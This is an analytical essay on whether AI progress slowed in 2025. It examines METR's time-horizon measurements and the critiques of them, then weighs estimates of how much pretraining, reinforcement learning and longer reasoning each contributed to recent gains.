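Time horizons grew faster in 2025 than their average rate since GPT-4, but slower than in the nine months after GPT-4o, when the first reasoning models arrived. That slowdown is the sceptics' best evidence. Fithian (2026) gives a reason to discount it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon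 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in that easier range, and none of the 2025 rise was.

METR's fitted trends show the same acceleration. On its enlarged task suite, the time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model of November 2025, and called it "on-trend". OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but the figure fits the rest of the series.

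### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

METR measured GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, which could help separate the gains from pretraining from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card reports a time horizon of "around 30 minutes". The figure is rough because METR ran quick tests on an earlier checkpoint, using a scaffold tuned for o1. GPT-4.5 does not appear in the log of models that METR later added to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

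METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes on the original tasks, so GPT-4.5's was about three times as long. That is consistent with the gap between the two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 5 points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The increase is further evidence against the plateau claim, though some of it may come from post-training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much cheaper model released three days before GPT-4.5, reached 56 minutes.

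Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, with an interval of 48 to 235, and METR did not measure it again on the enlarged suite. That was slightly longer than o3's 94 minutes but shorter than GPT-5's 138, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took far less training compute than Grok 4. xAI kept pretraining constant between Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a measurement of Grok 3 would have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, but METR's log doesn't include one.

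### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The most common objection is that the series relies on very few long tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, so researchers estimated the length of the other 26. According to METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

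Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. METR (2026) tried to correct for this in an analysis of its modelling assumptions and got horizons about 30% lower for leading models, but could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

A few tasks can also change a result substantially. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR removed the 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found the scores legitimate.

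One of the original paper's main authors answered the criticisms in January 2026, in notes on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). He accepted that single measurements were imprecise, writing that he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he argued that the paper was meant to estimate the slope of the long-run trend. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in their lengths would barely change the doubling time. Errors also tend to affect all models in the same direction, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every estimate.

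That defence is stronger over six years than over one. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that if researchers had systematically misjudged the long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The 113-day figure is vulnerable to this error because Opus 4.5's horizon depends on those tasks much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's does.

### The March 2026 correction

In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

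The mistake had exaggerated growth, so correcting it strengthens the sceptics' case. If the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time in 2025 would rise from 113 to about 130 days. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Applying both cuts in full to Opus 4.5 alone gives about 185 days, slightly longer than the 174-day doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a harsh assumption, since the other curves would probably lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon too. Even so, progress in 2025 would have roughly kept its earlier pace.

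### Software, messy work and reliability

Another objection is that the tasks are mostly software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

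Models also do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues found this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the work. The trend over time was similar for both. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, as little real work is, and METR later found that models' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

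A time horizon also depends on who was timed. On a small set of METR's own software changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon means an hour of work for a capable newcomer, and perhaps only minutes for someone who knows the project.

A model that fails half the time is not much use for work that is hard to check, so critics often prefer the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from a single curve with two fitted numbers, and results on very long tasks can shift the estimate for short ones. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite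 contains.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, went further in November 2026. Using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work, he argued that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do on real research tasks. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. These findings are a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real work. They don't establish a slowdown since 2024, because growth can be slower than a steep forecast and still be faster than before, and there are no comparable workplace data from 2024.

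### Horizons above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. No task in the enlarged suite takes longer than 30 hours, and few come close. When a model can do most of the long tasks, few harder ones remain to show where its success rate falls, so the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

In an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's record to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though a better record should not lower it. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

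In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

METR replaced that version of the chart on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that growth was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish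 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, almost exactly the 2025 rate. The reliability of the one-week figure depends on how many of the new long tasks people have completed under timed conditions, which was the weak point of the previous suite.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the suspicion that progress has been slower where no program can check the answer.

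### The slowdown and plateau claims

The series counts against the slowdown claim for software tasks with clear success criteria. A sceptic could still argue that progress slowed on work that is hard to score. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this among their messier tasks, but METR only began to include substantially more open-ended work in late 2026, so it has no long record of progress on such work.

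METR's chart doesn't show whether the plateau claim is right, because it plots horizons against release dates, not training compute. Each point reflects the combined effects of pretraining, post-training, test-time compute and the scaffold. On the same tasks, changing only the evaluation software lowered o3's estimated horizon from 94 to 78 minutes.

The skills that improved also suggest that pretraining wasn't the only cause. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31 by GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could plausibly teach a model to change course, although a better base model could help too.

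Comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4 is no more informative here than it was on coding benchmarks. METR estimated their time horizons on the original tasks at 75 minutes (interval 38 to 132) and 86 minutes (interval 44 to 144) respectively, a difference far too small to distinguish from noise.

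## Dividing the 2025 gains between pretraining, reasoning training and longer thinking

Returns to pretraining could have been weak in 2025 despite the fast overall growth, if reasoning training and longer thinking made up the difference. A few researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed, but they had only a handful of model pairs to work from, because outsiders rarely know which base model a reasoning model came from.

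### Reasoning measured in pretraining compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's first reasoning models, meaning how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match them. It plotted the benchmark scores of ordinary GPT models against their training compute and fitted an S-curve. It then found the reasoning model's score on the curve, read off the compute at that point and divided by GPT-4o's:

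compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches o1's score ÷ GPT-4o's training compute

On GPQA Diamond, the gain for o1 at its highest effort setting was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates the AIME contest, and found gains on the order of 10. It also tried o3, but that comparison is more speculative because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

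The result depends heavily on how steep the fitted curve is. Epoch AI had measured o1-preview at 70% on GPQA Diamond and early versions of GPT-4o at 49%. If o1 at high effort did at least as well as o1-preview, a ninefold increase in compute raised the score by at least 21 points, or at least 22 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI's trend across all developers rises by only 12 points per tenfold increase. On that slope, a 21-point gain would require about 56 times the compute. The GPT curve is probably steeper because successive GPT models also had better training methods, so some of the gains it attributes to compute came from those methods. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring such progress could make its estimate too low.

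The only other usable pair of models came from Anthropic. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. Because users can switch extended thinking off, Epoch AI could also divide the gain, which it attributed about equally to training and longer thinking. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold from each.

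That division is rough. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers produced some of the half of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training.

The gain from reasoning also differs by task. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had results from both reasoning and non-reasoning models, about 10% showed essentially no gain, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Reasoning helped a great deal in mathematics and very little in writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to test tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best, so the average gain in ordinary work is probably smaller. Better pretraining may matter relatively more for tasks that are hard to score.

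### Gains at equal answer length

In October 2025, Toby Ord used the same Claude data to correct for the length of the answers. He plotted scores against the number of tokens written, on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at different thinking budgets fell close to a straight line, and 3.5 Sonnet sat somewhat below it. Ord split the total gain into two parts:

total gain = [R(t) − B] + [R(T) − R(t)]

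B is 3.5 Sonnet's score, t is the number of tokens it wrote, R is the line for 3.7 Sonnet, and T is the number 3.7 Sonnet wrote at its longest setting. The first bracket is the gain at equal length, and the second is the gain from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
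| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, so they cost about 30 times as much. Part of the Mock AIME result comes from fitting a straight line near the bottom of what must be an S-curve, but the gain at equal length stayed much smaller with every S-curve Ord tried. If 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model, reasoning training contributed even less at equal length.

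The split depends on whether reasoning training or longer answers come first, and Ord's formula puts the training first. If 3.5 Sonnet had instead written answers 30 times as long before any reasoning training, and could not make use of the extra length, its score would have stayed the same. The later training would then deserve credit for all 34 points on MATH Level 5. Ord accepts that reasoning training allowed the model to use long answers productively. His 82% is therefore the share of the gain that requires extra computation on every question, not the share that longer answers would have brought on their own.

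### What more reinforcement learning brings

Ord then estimated the returns to further reasoning training in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He used two charts of AIME scores from OpenAI's o1 announcement. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. In OpenAI's chart for o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

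Ord then compared both with pretraining. Two earlier studies had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain, matching the step between earlier GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

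Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while reasoning training used a tiny fraction of what pretraining did. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled. By his conversion, developers had gained the equivalent of a full GPT generation using no more extra compute than one pretraining run. He thought a second such gain was out of reach because it would take a million times the total training compute.

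Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, agrees that more thinking is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer. But it argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because Ord read slopes from a few points on company charts. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one experiment, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope on OpenAI's chart would reduce the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold, the same as for test-time compute.

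Ord's evidence from later models is weaker. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which is what he would expect if OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not said it did, and GPT-5 may also have had a better base model.

A critic also objected to Ord's explanation for the poor returns. Ord had linked them to how little a model learns from each attempt when its only feedback is whether the answer was right. The critic pointed out that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve without flattening it. Growing answer length could flatten it, however. During DeepSeek-R1's training, answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. At that rate, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many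 steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers could avoid some of the loss by limiting answer length.

Ord's critics also argued that reinforcement learning raises the level of performance at which further thinking stops helping, so an older model given a hundred times as long to think may never solve problems that a newly trained one can. Ord agreed but replied that customers would still have to pay for the long answers.

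How long they have to pay depends on how quickly costs fall. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's price per token is higher, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but warns that this may be partly an artefact of benchmarks on which small, distilled models do unusually well.

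### Reasoning training on weaker and stronger base models

These methods are all meant to divide the total gain into separate contributions. Such a division may not exist if reasoning training works better on a stronger base model. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether it does, using models whose training they controlled, all much smaller than the frontier models.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Larger models reduced their failure rate faster for the same compute, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. When compute was limited, the 32-billion model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. Models of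 similar size also performed differently, with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama reaching about 50% on the test problems and the 72-billion Qwen about 59%. The training brought little improvement outside mathematics and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found less benefit from size. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning directly. The larger model scored higher on MATH in the end but gained no more from the reinforcement learning. The small model's gain grew substantially when it was given 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics. Those tokens added 20% to its pretraining compute, while the larger model had used four times as much compute as the small one.

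The two results differ partly because they use different measures. Suppose a small model improves from 30% to 50% and a large one from 60% to 80%. Both gain 20 points, so Bansal and colleagues would call the gains equal. But the large model has halved its failures, while the small one has cut them by less than a third, so Tan and colleagues would say the large model learned faster.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages together. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn it cheaply. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, the results fit this formula:

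score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C ÷ C₀)

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reinforcement learning compute, and C₀ a fixed reference amount of that compute. Lower loss predicted a higher final score, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as C₀ increased. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. That fits the finding of Bansal and colleagues that a larger model trained on the same text gained no more from reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text.

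If the formula also holds for large models, fixed shares do not exist. The scores below are invented to show why:

| Base model | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 50% |
| Stronger | 35% | 61% |

The total improvement, from 30% to 61%, is 31 points. Better pretraining adds 5 points if it comes before reasoning training and 11 if it comes after, and reasoning training adds the remaining 26 or 20. Either order is a valid way to divide the improvement, so pretraining's share is 16% or 35%.

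The interaction between earlier training and reinforcement learning is strongest when the base model has no chance of success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B never produced the target answer before reinforcement learning, which left its score at zero. A version that had already learned to produce the answer about 43% of the time could improve, because there were correct answers to reward.

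Companies also mix the stages, which makes finished models harder to compare. The ordinary version of xAI's Grok 3 did so well on AIME 2025 that Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests xAI trained it on the outputs of reasoning models.

### How fast reasoning compute grew

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1 and had released it four months later. Other developers gave some idea of the absolute scale:

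| Model | Reasoning-training compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI, released after the forecast) | not published | about 100%, in chip time |

The Microsoft and Nvidia figures understate the work because both companies first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models. If DeepSeek-R1 was typical of the frontier, compute for reasoning training needed to grow about 170-fold to reach 10^26 FLOP. At tenfold growth every three to five months, that would take 7 to 11 months, until about 2026. Epoch AI expected growth to slow then to about fourfold a year, the rate for training as a whole, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow too.

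Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025, sooner than the forecast implied, though only if chip time is the right measure. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close but had not quite reached it, and none of the three has published figures that would show whether he was right. Among open-weight models, Epoch AI's estimate of training compute for Kimi K2 Thinking is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP above the figure for the original K2. If reasoning training accounts for the difference, it took about 40% as much compute as pretraining, twice the ratio for DeepSeek-R1.

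The slowdown that Epoch AI thought might follow had not appeared in its index by September 2026. Better algorithms and better training problems may have made up for slower growth in compute, or new base models may have helped. Some companies may also have still had room to scale up.

### A limit to pretraining or a cheaper alternative

Labs may have moved to reasoning because it needed less compute, which would explain the shift just as well as the sceptics' view that pretraining had reached its limit. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their base models, while matching o1 on GPQA through pretraining would have taken nine times GPT-4o's compute. By these estimates, pretraining would have needed at least 40 times as much extra compute as reasoning training.

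Longer answers offset part of that saving. A model with three times the parameters, trained on three times as much text, would take nine times the pretraining compute and about three times as much compute per token, while reasoning can make answers 30 times as long. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion active parameters, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and normally answers in 500 tokens. A long reasoned answer from it takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, and a short answer from the larger model takes about 3 × 10^14. After a little over 100 billion difficult questions, the larger model would have saved enough compute on answers to make up for its extra pretraining. A very popular service might reach that number, but the developer would have to pay for the whole pretraining run before it knew how many customers would want such answers.

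Epoch AI's estimate can't rule out a limit to pretraining, because its curve assumes that more pretraining keeps raising scores. If returns had collapsed just above GPT-4o's scale, no amount of pretraining would match o1, and a gain of 9 would be far too low. GPT-4.5, the best check on that assumption, roughly matched o1-preview on GPQA but fell far behind o3-mini in competition mathematics.

The small experiments are also weak evidence against a limit. In chess, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, but Shen and colleagues' formula puts it at about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, which leaves most of the compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning also did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would be right, and extra pretraining often helped more. But the runs used less than a millionth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute,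 so they cannot show whether the same balance holds for frontier models.

Bansal and colleagues' result suggests that better pretraining text could account for some of the apparent gain from reasoning training. If a company had added pretraining text in 2025 that suited the problems it later used in reasoning training, its reasoning scores would have jumped, and outsiders would have credited the gain to reinforcement learning.
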